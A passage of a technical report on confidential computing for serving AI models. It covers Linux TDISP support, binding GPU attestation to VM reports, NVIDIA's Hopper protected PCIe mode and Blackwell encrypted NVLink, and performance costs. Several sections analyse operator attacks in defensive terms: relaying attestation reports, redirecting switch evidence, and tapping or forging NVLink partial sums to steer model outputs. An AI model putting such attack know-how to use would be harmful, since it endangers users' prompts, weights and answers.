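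It is practical to let the host run the process because it owns the device, controls the mailbox and sets up the memory mappings. Some devices may also need special preparation before or after a step, and Wang asked where this would go. The argument for letting the guest run the process is that the guest's data is at risk. TDISP requires the guest to examine and accept a device before it joins the guest's protected area.

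Linux developers later added code that divides the job between the host and the guest. The host binds the device to the VM, after which the device is locked and "awaits validation" by the guest, according to the kernel change that introduced this step. Another change, *PCI/TSM*, adds a channel for the guest to request reports and the device's move from locked to running. The host still delivers the messages, as on Intel's platform, but it acts on the guest's decision.

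Attestation depends more on who authorises the start than on who delivers the message. If the host could authorise it, a remote user could not be sure that anyone had checked the GPU before it received data. When only the guest can authorise it, software that the CPU can measure makes the decision, and users can rely on that measurement as they can with NVIDIA's ready state. TDISP's enforcement is stronger because the CPU itself blocks the device until the guest accepts it, whereas the driver enforces NVIDIA's ready state.

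Acceptance is not proof of a check, however. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, a set of Linux patches for AMD guests, gives the command for it:

`echo 1 > "/sys/bus/pci/devices/0000:01:00.0/tsm/accept"`

As with NVIDIA's command for the ready state, an operator who builds the VM could run this without any check, so users again depend on the VM's own measurement.

Intel's specification requires the VM to verify devices independently, but a leftover drafting note leaves open whether attestation is up to the tenant "or is it VMM?", meaning the hypervisor. Attestation protects a user from the operator only if the tenant is responsible for it.

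### Tying the device's report to the VM's report

A remote user checking the whole arrangement receives a report about the VM, signed by the CPU, and a report about the GPU, signed by the GPU itself. Both reports may be genuine even if the GPU has never been attached to that VM.

Trikalinou (2025), a security engineer at Microsoft, described this binding problem in the abstract of a Linux Security Summit talk. There is no standard way to prove that the two reports came from the same confidential VM. An attacker could therefore save a device's report, start a VM without that device and present the old report alongside the new VM's. A relying party that accepts both might release a secret, such as the key to a model's weights, to a VM that lacks the approved GPU.

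A nonce in the device's report would let the verifier detect a replayed old report, but it would not stop a relay attack. The operator could forward the nonce to a genuine GPU in another server and return that GPU's fresh report.

Software inside the VM, by contrast, can rely on the reports to describe the device bound to its own VM, because the TSM has confirmed their hashes. However, it has no way to pass this assurance to someone outside.

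One way to tie a device's evidence to the VM's report is to put a hash of the evidence in the report. Intel's and AMD's CPU reports both have a 64-byte field for data that the VM supplies, and a SHA-384 hash is 48 bytes. If the hash in the signed report doesn't match the hash of the GPU's evidence, the two do not belong together. The field also has to fit the verifier's nonce and often a key for the connection, so the software would hash these together with the evidence.

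Trikalinou proposes a *TPM NVIndex* instead. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip, or a piece of software imitating one, that stores measurements and signs statements about them. An NV index is a small storage slot inside it. In one plausible version of the scheme:

1. The VM's software checks the GPU and writes a hash of its evidence to the slot.
2. The TPM signs a statement of the slot's contents.
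3. The VM's CPU report identifies the key that the TPM used.
4. The verifier follows the chain from the CPU to the TPM, and from the TPM to the GPU's evidence.

The slot could also record a GPU that someone attaches after the VM has started. But either method depends on the software that supplies the hash. If an operator with administrator access inside the VM can supply any value, they could supply the hash of a distant GPU's report, and the verifier couldn't tell the difference. The verifier therefore has to recognise the VM's software and know that it records only devices the TSM has confirmed.

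The format of the evidence was also unsettled in December 2025, when the Linux Plumbers Conference's *session timetable* (2025) included a talk by Poirier and Fossati on moving toward a standard attestation token for assigned devices. A server with eight GPUs adds the problem of combining many such reports into one result.

### What was available in 2026

Linux developers are adding TDISP in stages, so a system may have link encryption without yet letting devices access private memory. The Linux Plumbers Conference slides *Confidential Devices (TEE I/O)* divide the work into four phases, with attestation last.

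| Phase | Progress in Linux |
|---|---|
| 1. Device authentication and link encryption, on the host | AMD's version merged in December 2025; Intel's posted in March 2026 |
| 2. Locking and accepting devices, in the guest | Patches for AMD posted in February 2026 and for Arm in April |
| 3. Access to private memory and registers, on the host | Draft patches from May 2025 |
| 4. Attestation | Still a discussion topic in December 2025; Arm's draft includes some checks |

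The AMD code entered mainline Linux on 6 December 2025 for release in Linux 6.19, according to the *History log of /linux/drivers/pci/tsm.c*. Torvalds's message lists only "skeleton support" for binding a device and handling guest requests. In October, *PCI/TSM* (Williams, 2025) had limited the goal to encrypted links without confidential device assignment. This authenticates devices and may defeat a probe on the PCIe link, but the devices still cannot access the VM's private memory.

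Intel's version took longer. In *PCI/TSM*, Intel engineer Xu (2026) aimed to get patches that cover only link encryption into Linux 7.1, a target Xu called "quite aggressive". *coco/tdx-host* (Gao, 2026) records that one preparatory piece, a virtual device that represents the TDX module, had reached a development branch by 22 May 2026. The third phase affects several parts of the kernel, including its virtualisation code. Xu had already posted 30 draft patches for that phase in 2025, in *Host side (KVM/VFIO/IOMMUFD) support for TDISP using TSM*.

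Companies don't have to wait for mainline Linux, because AMD publishes its host and guest code separately. Kardashevskiy mentions trying this code on several test devices. A cloud provider could run a kernel modified with it, but customers would then need reference values for that kernel.

Processor support has arrived before software support. Intel says its Xeon 6 processors support TDX Connect, and it expected operating systems and devices to be ready later in 2025. Mainline Linux, at least, was not ready in time. That December, Intel (2025) disclosed flaws in the Xeon 6 implementation that might let an attacker read data or gain privileges, and rated them low in severity. AMD's white paper doesn't name a processor, but the code in Linux 6.19 shows that AMD's design is more than a proposal.

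For anyone serving AI models, the main weakness is GPU support. Intel says NVIDIA plans to support this kind of trusted device access on Blackwell, but in August 2025 Nertney and Mandakolathur still described TDISP as a future option in NVIDIA's white paper. A year later, Asad and Grunseid reported that it was not yet shipping on their B200 system. These reports suggest that in the second half of 2026, model weights and prompts still reached confidential Blackwell GPUs through a bounce buffer.

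Network cards would benefit too. The main example in AMD's white paper is a SmartNIC, a programmable network card that processes customers' data, but the paper doesn't name a product that supports TDISP. A card would need its own DSM and IDE hardware before a VM could admit it. Using one to connect servers also raises questions about what happens beyond the card. PCIe switches need less, because with selective IDE they only have to forward the encrypted packets.

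A server with eight GPUs and several network cards could also run out of encrypted streams. Each device needs at least one, and according to the Linux documentation, the CPU's PCIe hardware may support only a limited number. Even with enough streams, IDE would protect only PCIe traffic. The partial sums of tensor parallelism travel over NVLink, which needs separate protection.

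## Protected PCIe mode: eight Hopper GPUs in one confidential VM

NVIDIA's protected PCIe mode (PPCIE) assigns all eight GPUs in a Hopper server, and the four NVSwitches that connect them, to a single confidential VM. Data on PCIe stays encrypted, as it does for a single GPU, but data sent between GPUs over NVLink is unencrypted.

### Why NVIDIA gave up encryption between GPUs

NVIDIA's first multi-GPU design relied on the copy engines in Hopper GPUs, which can encrypt data. A copy engine on the sending GPU encrypts a partial result, the ciphertext crosses NVLink, and a copy engine on the receiving GPU decrypts it. The links and switches never handle plaintext, so users don't have to trust them.

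This detour constrains the data path and adds latency, which can reduce performance for some workloads, according to NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)*. Tensor parallelism is especially sensitive to this latency because it needs many small exchanges. If encryption added a hypothetical 20 microseconds to each of the 8,320 all-reduces in a 128-token reply from Llama-3.1-8B, the reply would take about 0.17 seconds longer.

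GPUs can also exchange data through the CPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of what protected serving costs, treats this as the secure option for H100s because their NVLink traffic is unprotected. But the data then crosses PCIe twice, and PCIe is much slower than NVLink.

When NVIDIA announced that PPCIE was generally available on its eight-GPU H100 and H200 servers, it cited only performance as its reason for removing NVLink encryption.

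### What takes the place of encryption

An NVSwitch forwards data between GPUs, and the software that configures it determines which GPUs can reach each other. If the hypervisor or another customer controlled a switch, they might be able to send partial results to a GPU outside the hospital's VM. PPCIE therefore gives one VM exclusive use of the switches, according to NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support*. The VM runs the switch driver and Fabric Manager, NVIDIA's program for configuring the switches.

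On Hopper, users also have to trust the switches, which handle every partial sum in plain text. A switch with malicious firmware could read or change those sums, so users need evidence about the switches as well as the GPUs. On Blackwell, encrypted links remove the need to trust the switches.

According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, switch evidence requires an LS10 switch chip and a switch driver that both support PPCIE. The procedure resembles GPU attestation, except that the verifier uses a RIM only for the switch's firmware, not for the driver. The resulting claims, listed in NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims*, include the switch's firmware version and whether secure boot and debugging are on.

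The operator chooses the mode. Lenovo Press gives instructions for setting it with NVIDIA's administration tool while preparing the GPUs for the VM. Because the operator controls this setting, the hospital's VM has to check that its GPUs and switches are in PPCIE mode.

### NVIDIA's verifier, step by step

NVIDIA provides a program for this check, the PPCIE verifier, which runs inside the VM. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes its steps, and NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* includes the output of a sample run on an H100 server:

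1. The verifier counts the devices and finds eight GPUs and four NVSwitches.
2. It checks that each GPU and each switch is configured for confidential computing.
3. It generates a nonce, which begins with f8a6, and collects evidence from GPUs 0 to 7. Either a local verifier or NVIDIA's remote service, NRAS, checks the evidence. The result is "True".
4. Because the GPUs passed, it continues to the switches. It generates a second nonce, which begins with 1683, and collects and checks evidence from all four. The result is again "True".
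5. It checks the topology, meaning how the GPUs and switches are connected.
6. It sets the GPUs to the ready state and prints a table. The table shows "SUCCESS" for the GPU pre-checks, switch pre-checks, GPU attestation, switch attestation and topology checks.

This procedure is sensible for someone who controls the VM, but it gives a remote user less assurance because the verifier generated both nonces itself. If the operator sent the hospital a saved copy of the reports, the hospital could not tell from the nonces that they were old.

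Because the verifier uses two nonces, there is also no shared number connecting the GPU reports to the switch reports. The verifier requests both sets in the same run, but an outsider has to trust its output for that. The final table is ordinary text that anyone with root access could produce. As with the ready state on a single GPU, the hospital has to rely on the CPU's measurement of the VM to show that the genuine verifier ran.

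The sample run uses the command options of version 1, which NVIDIA has since deprecated. Version 2 is more useful to outsiders because, according to NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide*, it accepts a nonce from the caller and can read GPU and switch evidence from files. The guide's example uses one nonce for both files, so the hospital could choose a nonce and ask for all twelve reports to include it.

The reports can also go to a verifier outside the VM. Google Cloud's message format for PPCIE attestation holds a list of GPU reports and a list of switch reports. An outside verifier removes the need to trust the operator's copy, but it still has to establish that the twelve devices belong together.

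### What the topology check compares

NVIDIA describes the topology check only as confirming that the devices are securely connected in the expected configuration. The claims show what data is available for this:

- Each GPU's claims can list the identifiers of the switches it is connected to.
- Each switch's claims can include its own identifier and a list of the GPUs it is connected to.

In an eight-GPU Hopper server, every GPU connects to all four switches. All eight GPUs should therefore list the same four identifiers, which should belong to the switches that just passed attestation. Each switch should also list eight GPUs.

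Matching is more reliable from GPU to switch than from switch to GPU, because NVIDIA lists no claim for a GPU's own interface identifier. Someone working only from the claims can count the GPUs that a switch reports but can't match each one to an attested GPU.

To see why the check is needed, suppose an operator has two servers, A and B. The switches in A run old firmware with a flaw that lets an attacker copy traffic, while those in B are up to date. The hospital's VM runs on A. When the verifier requests switch evidence, the operator's hypervisor forwards the request, with its nonce, to the switches in B.

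Every report is genuine and recent, so without a topology check the eight GPUs and four switches would all pass, and the hospital's prompts would travel through the flawed switches in A. The check stops the attack because A's GPUs list switches A1 to A4, while the switch evidence comes from B1 to B4.

The check also catches a substituted GPU. If one GPU in A is in the wrong mode and the operator supplies a report from a GPU in B instead, that report lists B's switches rather than A's.

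It would not catch an operator who forwarded all twelve requests to B, because B's reports are consistent with each other. To rule that out, the verifier must tie the devices' reports to the VM's own report.

The connection claims are optional and appear only in version 3.0 of NVIDIA's claims format. An outside verifier that relies on them should reject any report without them, because an operator could otherwise avoid the comparison by using the older format.

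### Restrictions on the mode

NVIDIA's release notes for driver version 580 (2025) limit PPCIE to air-cooled servers in which one VM receives all eight GPUs and all four switches, so an operator can't give four GPUs to each of two customers. The alternative is to put every GPU in ordinary confidential mode and assign each one to its own VM, but then a model can't be split across the GPUs over NVLink.

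Eight 80 GB H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, so a trillion-parameter model fits at 4 bits per parameter but not at 8. Connecting a second server is harder in confidential mode because GPUDirect RDMA, which sends data directly from a GPU's memory to the network, does not work.

The release notes also restrict how programs move data between GPUs:

- NCCL, NVIDIA's library for all-reduces and similar operations, is the only supported communication library.
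- GPUs can exchange data directly over NVLink but not over PCIe.
- Separate processes can't share GPU memory through CUDA's interprocess communication feature.
- Programs can't use CUDA's multicast functions, which send the same data to several GPUs.

Most serving software can use NCCL, but an engine that relies on its own all-reduce code for speed may have to stop using that code.

NVIDIA's software normally replaces the keys that encrypt PCIe traffic periodically, but PPCIE does not support this. The counter that gives each message a unique number can therefore run out, which crashes the application. NVIDIA also warns that an attacker with administrator or physical access could collect a large amount of data encrypted under one key and try to break the encryption. Getting new keys requires shutting down the VM and starting another, which must then be attested.

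Users also have limited control over what counts as a pass. The verifier applies a policy, a set of rules about which claims must hold, and NVIDIA says the built-in policies are not configurable. A hospital that wants to refuse firmware below a certain version can't add that rule to them. Version 2 lets a relying party supply its own policy file, so this restriction may matter less in future. The *Quick Start Guide* does not explain whether such a file replaces the built-in rules or adds to them.

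### Could someone tap the links?

In ordinary confidential mode, someone who probes the link between the CPU and a GPU obtains only ciphertext. PPCIE mode adds the assumption that nobody has tampered with the connections between the GPUs and the switches.

NVIDIA's stated goals do not make clear whether they cover such tampering. Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against probes on the PCIe and memory buses but do not mention NVLink there, and they do not say how sophisticated a physical attack must be to fall out of scope.

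A user asked about this on NVIDIA's developer forum, in a thread called *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*. NVIDIA confirmed that a physical attacker could compromise data on NVLink, and called the mode "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security" made to meet customer demand. It also described three obstacles to such an attack. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to obtain a protocol analyser, which records and decodes a link's traffic. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach the analyser. That modification might disturb the signal enough to slow the system or corrupt data, which the user might notice.

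This argument has some force because PCIe analysers are common laboratory equipment, whereas an NVLink attacker might have to build one and work out the data format. The links are also very fast. The A100, from the generation before Hopper, had 12 links per GPU at 50 GB per second each, according to *NVBleed* (2025). A probe on one link would capture only part of the traffic, and the attacker would have to repeat the work on the circuit board for every server they wanted to tap.

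Someone with those skills might also find the confidential VM itself an easier target. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of security flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential VMs. An attacker who breaks into the VM gets the prompts and outputs without having to reconstruct them from partial sums.

These obstacles are weakest against the operator, though, the adversary attestation is supposed to guard against. An operator owns the boards, can take a server out of service for as long as the work takes, and can then assign a chosen customer to it. The operator is also the person most likely to notice a disturbed signal, because a remote user would see only a slow service, which has many innocent causes.

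A proprietary protocol also doesn't stay secret indefinitely. *NVBleed* used software to reverse-engineer parts of the first two versions of NVLink, and found that timing and performance counters leaked information about other programs' activity. This shows that outsiders can learn how NVLink behaves without NVIDIA's documentation. It doesn't show that a probe on Hopper would succeed, because the work didn't involve tapping a wire or decoding its traffic. NVIDIA must also have some way to test its own links, and a well-funded attacker might obtain that equipment. Once someone has decoded the format, they can use that knowledge on every server of the same type.

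The GPU's own memory also holds plaintext, but Gu and colleagues point out that opening the chip package to reach it is likely to destroy the chip. NVLink connections run across the circuit board, where an attacker can reach them without opening a chip.

The argument gives reasonable grounds to dismiss the threat from a curious technician or another customer. It does not show that the operator *cannot* read the traffic, because it concerns only cost and difficulty, and NVIDIA has published no estimate of either.

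### Changing the traffic

Gu and colleagues could not test the multi-GPU mode on their server, but they note in an appendix that an attacker at the NVLinks or NVSwitches might tamper with transfers as well as observe them. Tampering matters more than observation for model identity, because it can change the answer from the one the measured weights would have produced.

An attacker who can both read and replace messages can do more than cause random errors. In the toy layer from earlier, one GPU computes (3, 4), the other computes (10, 12), and they exchange these results to get (13, 16). Suppose the attacker wants the total to be (0, 7) instead:

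- The first GPU will add whatever it receives to (3, 4), so the attacker sends it (−3, 3).
- The second GPU will add whatever it receives to (10, 12), so the attacker sends it (−10, −5).

Both GPUs now have the same result, (0, 7), and continue from there. They hold the genuine weights, and all twelve attestation reports remain valid. The attacker could calculate each false message only because the attacker could read the partial results. An authentication tag of the kind NVIDIA uses on PCIe would prevent this attack. An ordinary error-detecting code would not, because it uses no secret key, so the attacker could compute a correct code for the false message.

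In practice, this would be much harder than listening. The attacker would need a device in the connection that could hold back messages and replace them at full speed, on enough links to control the result. Neither Gu and colleagues nor NVIDIA's forum reply describes anyone doing this.

The attack also wouldn't save money for an operator who wants to serve a cheaper model, because the eight GPUs would still have to run the genuine one. It makes sense only for someone who wants to control particular answers and can spend heavily to do so. A user worried about such an attacker would need something that PPCIE attestation does not provide, such as GPUs that authenticate their NVLink traffic or physical inspection of the servers.

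## Encrypted NVLink in Blackwell servers

Unlike Hopper GPUs in protected PCIe mode, Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the data they send each other over NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a Blackwell mode that assigns up to eight GPUs to one confidential VM and encrypts the NVLink traffic between them.

Hopper could encrypt traffic between GPUs only by sending it through the copy engines. Blackwell has encryption hardware on NVLink itself, which runs at or near the link's full speed, according to NVIDIA's reply in a developer forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

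Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA calls this feature "Multi-Party Trust NVLink encryption". Nertney and Mandakolathur call the mode multiple GPU pass-through, and they do not use the other name or define the parties it implies. NVIDIA abbreviates the single-GPU version as SPT, so "Multi-Party Trust" may be a misreading of the matching initials, MPT.

### What encryption does for the partial sums

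On Hopper, an attacker with a device on the links could read the toy layer's partial results, (3, 4) and (10, 12), and replace them to produce a total of the attacker's choice. Encryption stops this attack because the attacker can't read the numbers and so can't work out what to send instead.

Without an authentication tag, however, the attacker could still corrupt the answer blindly. AES-GCM encrypts data by flipping some of its bits, and only someone with the key knows which ones. Suppose a GPU sends the number 12, which is 1100 in binary, and the encryption flips the middle two bits:

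1. The link carries 1010.
2. The attacker flips the first bit, which gives 0010.
3. The receiving GPU flips the middle two bits back and gets 0100, or 4.

The receiving GPU then computes (13, 8) instead of (13, 16). If the message had a tag, the GPU would detect the change and reject the message.

NVIDIA has not stated clearly that NVLink messages carry tags. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPUs use 256-bit AES-GCM on all paths in and out, which would include NVLink. But they are also describing Hopper, whose NVLink traffic is plain text in protected PCIe mode, so the statement can't be true of every path. Asad and Grunseid describe data on Blackwell's NVLink as integrity-protected but did not test this.

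Tags are therefore likely, but NVIDIA has not published the message format. It also has not explained how a GPU would detect a replayed NVLink message, such as a partial sum that an attacker records at one layer and sends again at the next. Counters prevent such replays on PCIe, and NVLink may use them too.

### Who sets the keys

NVIDIA's white paper, deployment guide and list of attestation claims leave out who creates the NVLink keys and when, and which GPUs share a key. Nertney and Mandakolathur give only general facts about keys in confidential mode. The hypervisor cannot access the slots that hold the keys, and the hardware destroys the keys when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets.

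In one plausible design, the driver would create the link keys and send them to each GPU through the SPDM session it already has with that GPU. A GPU outside the VM would then have no key, so it couldn't read or forge partial sums even if the operator redirected traffic to it.

The GPUs could instead agree on keys among themselves. Each GPU would then have to authenticate the others, or an impostor could join the exchange. A remote user would want to know which design NVIDIA chose, because it determines whether the GPUs exchanging data are guaranteed to be the ones that passed attestation.

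The number of keys also affects how much damage a compromised GPU can do. Eight GPUs form 28 pairs, and if each pair has its own key, a compromised GPU can read only the traffic it sends or receives. If all eight share one key, that GPU could read everything on the links and forge messages from the others.

NVIDIA has not said whether it replaces the link keys while a VM runs. As of August 2025, NVIDIA did not support key replacement on Blackwell GPUs, even in single-GPU mode. NVLink carries far more data than PCIe, so an eavesdropper could collect data encrypted under one key much faster.

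### What the switches can see and disrupt

On Blackwell, the operator can keep control of the NVSwitches, which the confidential VM controls on Hopper. *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026) describes installing Fabric Manager on the host, where it controls the switches through a Linux module called `ib_umad`. Only Hopper switches are put into a protected mode and passed to the VM. In the guide's example of a DGX B200, an eight-GPU server, the host passes all eight GPUs to the VM but no switches.

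Nertney notes that Fabric Manager can also run in a separate maintenance VM or in the confidential VM itself. Targon, which rents out GPUs, publishes the same host-based instructions for driver 590.

Giving the host this control would make little sense if the switches could read the traffic, which suggests that encryption runs from GPU to GPU and the switches forward data without the keys, as PCIe switches do with selective IDE. NVIDIA has not confirmed this. If the switches instead decrypted and re-encrypted the data, encryption would protect the data only on the connections, and users would still have to trust the switches with every partial sum.

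Even with encryption from GPU to GPU, a switch has to know where to send each message. It can probably see the source, destination, size and timing, and these may reveal something about the work:

- With tensor parallelism, the number of all-reduces shows roughly how many tokens the model has generated.
- With expert parallelism, the amount of data sent to each GPU hints at which experts the model chose, and that choice depends on the prompt.

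These are inferences from how the traffic works, not demonstrated attacks on Blackwell. *NVBleed* found leaks on older versions of NVLink, which gives these inferences some support.

An operator who controls the switches can also cut the links. Fabric Manager divides the GPUs into partitions, and GPUs within a partition can communicate over NVLink. Kubernetes' *Fabric Manager partitioning* describes software that activates and deactivates these partitions for different workloads. Deactivating the hospital's partition would stop its model from working, but it would not let the operator substitute a different answer. NVIDIA excludes protection against such denial of service from its goals.

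### What multi-GPU attestation reports

NVIDIA's *Attestation Examples* included a "Blackwell Multi-GPU Attestation Example" by 27 October 2025. NVIDIA's *CPP SDK Examples* lists it among the examples for a Python toolkit that NVIDIA has since deprecated. Intel's own service also supports B200 multi-GPU attestation (Intel, 2026).

NVIDIA uses the same attestation claims for a single Blackwell GPU as for a Hopper GPU, so a Blackwell server with eight GPUs should produce eight GPU reports like Hopper's, plus the CPU's report on the VM.

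It probably produces no switch reports, because NVIDIA documents switch attestation only for protected PCIe mode, which exists only on Hopper. This leaves the hospital with evidence of uneven quality:

| What the hospital wants to know | What it can rely on |
|---|---|
| Are the GPUs genuine, with approved firmware? | A signed report from each GPU |
| Are they in confidential mode? | A query by software inside the VM |
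| Is NVLink encryption on? | An inference from the mode and the driver version |
| Do the switches run approved firmware? | No documented evidence |
| Are the GPUs connected to the same switches? | An optional claim for each GPU |

The lack of switch evidence is acceptable if the switches handle only ciphertext, but the user then needs to know that encryption is on. The claims NVIDIA lists include nothing about link encryption or link keys. The list also seems not to have been updated for Blackwell, since its description of the architecture check names only Hopper and the earlier Ampere generation.

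Software inside the VM can find out more. Nertney uses this command to display the GPU's confidential state and multi-GPU mode:

`nvidia-smi conf-compute -q`

The guide's only sample output comes from a Hopper system. It shows the confidential state as "OFF" and the multi-GPU mode as "Protected PCIe", so a program that checks only the confidential state could misread the output. Nertney also gives commands that show whether the GPUs can reach each other over NVLink, but a link can work without being encrypted.

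The hospital therefore has to infer that encryption is on. It needs evidence that the GPUs are B200s in confidential mode, that the driver supports encrypted NVLink, and that nobody has modified the driver or the program that checks the mode. Evidence for the last point depends on the CPU's measurement of the VM.

A single user's report on NVIDIA's forum suggests that the driver would leave NVLink off rather than send data over it unencrypted. Before NVIDIA released support for encrypted NVLink, the user started a confidential VM with eight GPUs and found that NVLink did not appear at all. NVIDIA has not published a guarantee that the driver behaves this way.

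The optional claim about switches is also less useful than on Hopper, because without switch reports a verifier can check only that all eight GPUs list the same switch identifiers. NVIDIA has not specified whether Blackwell GPUs supply the claim.

### Why multicast is unavailable

An all-reduce must leave every GPU with the same total. A GPU that has computed part of the total can send a separate copy to each of the other seven. With multicast, it sends one copy and the NVSwitch duplicates it for the others. An activation vector in Llama-3.1-8B takes up 8 KB at 16 bits per number, so with multicast the GPUs send 8 KB instead of 56 KB to share a complete vector.

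Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks multicast on their B200s. They cite NVIDIA's white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur for this, but it does not mention multicast.

Encryption between GPUs is a likely reason. If each pair of GPUs has its own key, GPU 2 cannot decrypt a message meant for GPU 1, and the switch cannot re-encrypt it without the keys. Even with a shared key, sending both GPUs the same encrypted message would fail if each pair counts its own messages. The sender's next message might be number 8 for GPU 1 and number 20 for GPU 2, so at least one of them would reject an identical copy.

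NVSwitches can also use the multicast functions to add numbers from several GPUs as they pass through. A switch that could read the toy layer's first two numbers, 3 and 10, would send 13 to every GPU. It can't add them if it receives only their encrypted forms.

NVIDIA also excludes CUDA's multicast functions from protected PCIe mode on Hopper, where NVLink carries plain text, so encryption can't fully explain the exclusion. Some other part of confidential mode may conflict with multicast, or NVIDIA may not have adapted the functions to it.

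Losing multicast affects speed but not the model's answer. For example, FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines for language models, has a fast routine that combines an all-reduce with the normalisation step that follows. Asad and Grunseid had to change their serving software to use a version of this routine that doesn't use multicast.

Hopper's protected PCIe mode requires NCCL, but Blackwell is less restrictive. On Asad and Grunseid's B200s, the serving engine's own all-reduce code worked in confidential mode, including the step where processes share memory.

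The lack of multicast can also affect speed comparisons. In the benchmark in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the unprotected server ran without the serving engine's symmetric-memory option, which can use multicast. The comparison may therefore leave out some of the speed that an unprotected server could gain from multicast.

### Does Blackwell encrypt GPU memory?

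*Confidential LLM Inference* (September 2025) states that B100 GPUs introduce encryption for both NVLink and HBM, the high-bandwidth memory next to the GPU chip. It gives no source for this, and its GPU experiments used only an H100. Asad and Grunseid also state that the B200's memory is encrypted, but they did not test this.

NVIDIA's documents suggest that Blackwell GPUs do not encrypt their memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur do not list memory encryption among the GPUs' features, but they mention keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories". This could mean that GPU memory is encrypted, or only that transfers in and out of it are.

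The August 2025 release notes are better evidence because they describe two Blackwell GPUs in nearly identical terms. NVIDIA adds that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts its traffic with external memory, but does not say this about the B200. The physical design could explain the difference. The RTX PRO 6000's memory chips sit on the circuit board, where an attacker could attach a probe, while the B200's HBM is inside the same package as the GPU.

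Performance measurements are also consistent with unencrypted HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* predicted that memory encryption would noticeably slow Blackwell GPUs. In Asad and Grunseid's training tests, confidential mode did not affect HBM performance. This is weak evidence because fast encryption hardware could produce the same result.

The B200 therefore most likely encrypts NVLink but not HBM. Model weights and the KV cache would then be stored unencrypted in its memory, protected by the same kind of access controls as on Hopper and by the difficulty of opening the chip package.

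### From announcement to working servers

NVIDIA announced Blackwell in March 2024. The user who started the forum thread quotes a brief in which NVIDIA promised encrypted NVLink transfers without a loss of performance. The software arrived much later.

In an August 2025 NVIDIA document, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed the eight-GPU mode among those NVIDIA "currently supports". But NVIDIA's release notes for driver 580, published the same month, allowed only one B200 per confidential VM and called this limit temporary. The release notes are more reliable on this point because they cover a specific driver. The forum thread also supports them, since NVIDIA answered the eight-GPU user's report of missing NVLink by saying that encrypted NVLink for the B200 would come in a later release.

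A user later confirmed in the same thread that eight-GPU B200 systems were working with driver 590 and "full NVLink encryption". Nertney added Blackwell to the deployment guide on 7 January 2026, and the April edition lists the B200's multi-GPU mode as supported with both AMD and Intel CPUs. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for confidential containers also include this mode.

In 2026, Asad and Grunseid showed that people outside NVIDIA could run large models in this mode, using eight B200s with driver 595.71.05. NVIDIA's benchmark used the same driver on a server with B300s, the next version of the GPU. NVIDIA says that encrypted NVLink supports up to eight B200s or up to eight B300s.

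## What the protection costs in serving speed

Before Blackwell, researchers had reason to think that encrypting traffic between GPUs would make large models impractically slow. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect on H100s in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. No available driver could encrypt this traffic, so they wrote their own encryption code, which ran on the GPUs' general-purpose processors. With four GPUs, training took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL.

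Most of the delay came from the number of messages. In the kind of all-reduce tested, each of n GPUs has to encrypt or decrypt data 4(n − 1) times, which is 12 times with four GPUs. GPT-2-XL needed 142 all-reduces per training step, so each GPU encrypted or decrypted data 1,704 times per step. Sending fewer, larger messages cut the slowdown to a factor of 3.03.

Blackwell's dedicated encryption hardware greatly reduces the slowdown. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight B200s, training took 11 to 24% longer with protection. They mainly studied serving, where the loss ranged from almost nothing to 39%, depending largely on the software.

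### A paired benchmark on eight B200s

Asad and Grunseid ran each test twice on the same server, with the same disks, model files and GPUs. The protected run used confidential mode on the GPUs and an Intel TDX confidential VM. They turned both off for the unprotected run, so the difference includes the effect of protecting the CPU side. They rebooted before every measurement because leftovers from an earlier test could slow the next one. An early run without a reboot showed a 16% loss on a workload whose actual loss was 2%.

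Asad, Grunseid and Daniyal Khan all work for Confidential.ai. The August 2026 listing of the paper adds Khan as first author. The company's name suggests a commercial interest in reporting small slowdowns, although the paper also reports large ones.

They found that confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own calculations. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found the same on a B300, which multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. Almost all the slowdown occurs when the CPU communicates with a GPU or GPUs communicate with each other.

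### Twelve microseconds per command

The CPU directs a GPU by submitting kernels, which are small programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication. On one B200, a submission took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 microseconds with it. Asad and Grunseid attribute the roughly 12 extra microseconds to the encrypted channel that carries commands to the GPU.

This sounds negligible, but a model needs many kernels for every token. In one test they ran the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B on vLLM, a widely used serving engine, with eight requests at once. Each step produced one token for each request:

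1. Without protection, the server generated 1,772 tokens per second. A step of eight tokens therefore took 8 / 1,772 seconds, or 4.51 ms.
2. With protection, it generated 1,179 tokens per second, or 6.79 ms per step.
3. Protection therefore added 2.28 ms.
4. The engine submits about 185 kernels or groups of kernels per step. At 12.25 microseconds each, they add 2.27 ms.

The prediction fits this run almost exactly, but the added time per submission varies. In Asad and Grunseid's synthetic test, a step with 181 submissions took 3.71 ms longer under protection, or about 20 microseconds per submission. When all eight GPUs were in confidential mode together, a submission took about 31 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid advise treating 12 microseconds as a minimum.

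Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, saw a similar jump on B300s. The overhead of starting a kernel doubled when they moved from one GPU to Blackwell's multi-GPU mode, and they could not explain why. They work for Tinfoil, which runs models in confidential VMs and so has this overhead in its own service.

An operator can reduce the relative slowdown by batching more requests into each step, because the extra 2.28 ms does not grow with batch size. It adds 50% to a 4.51 ms step but 15% to a 15 ms step with a larger batch.

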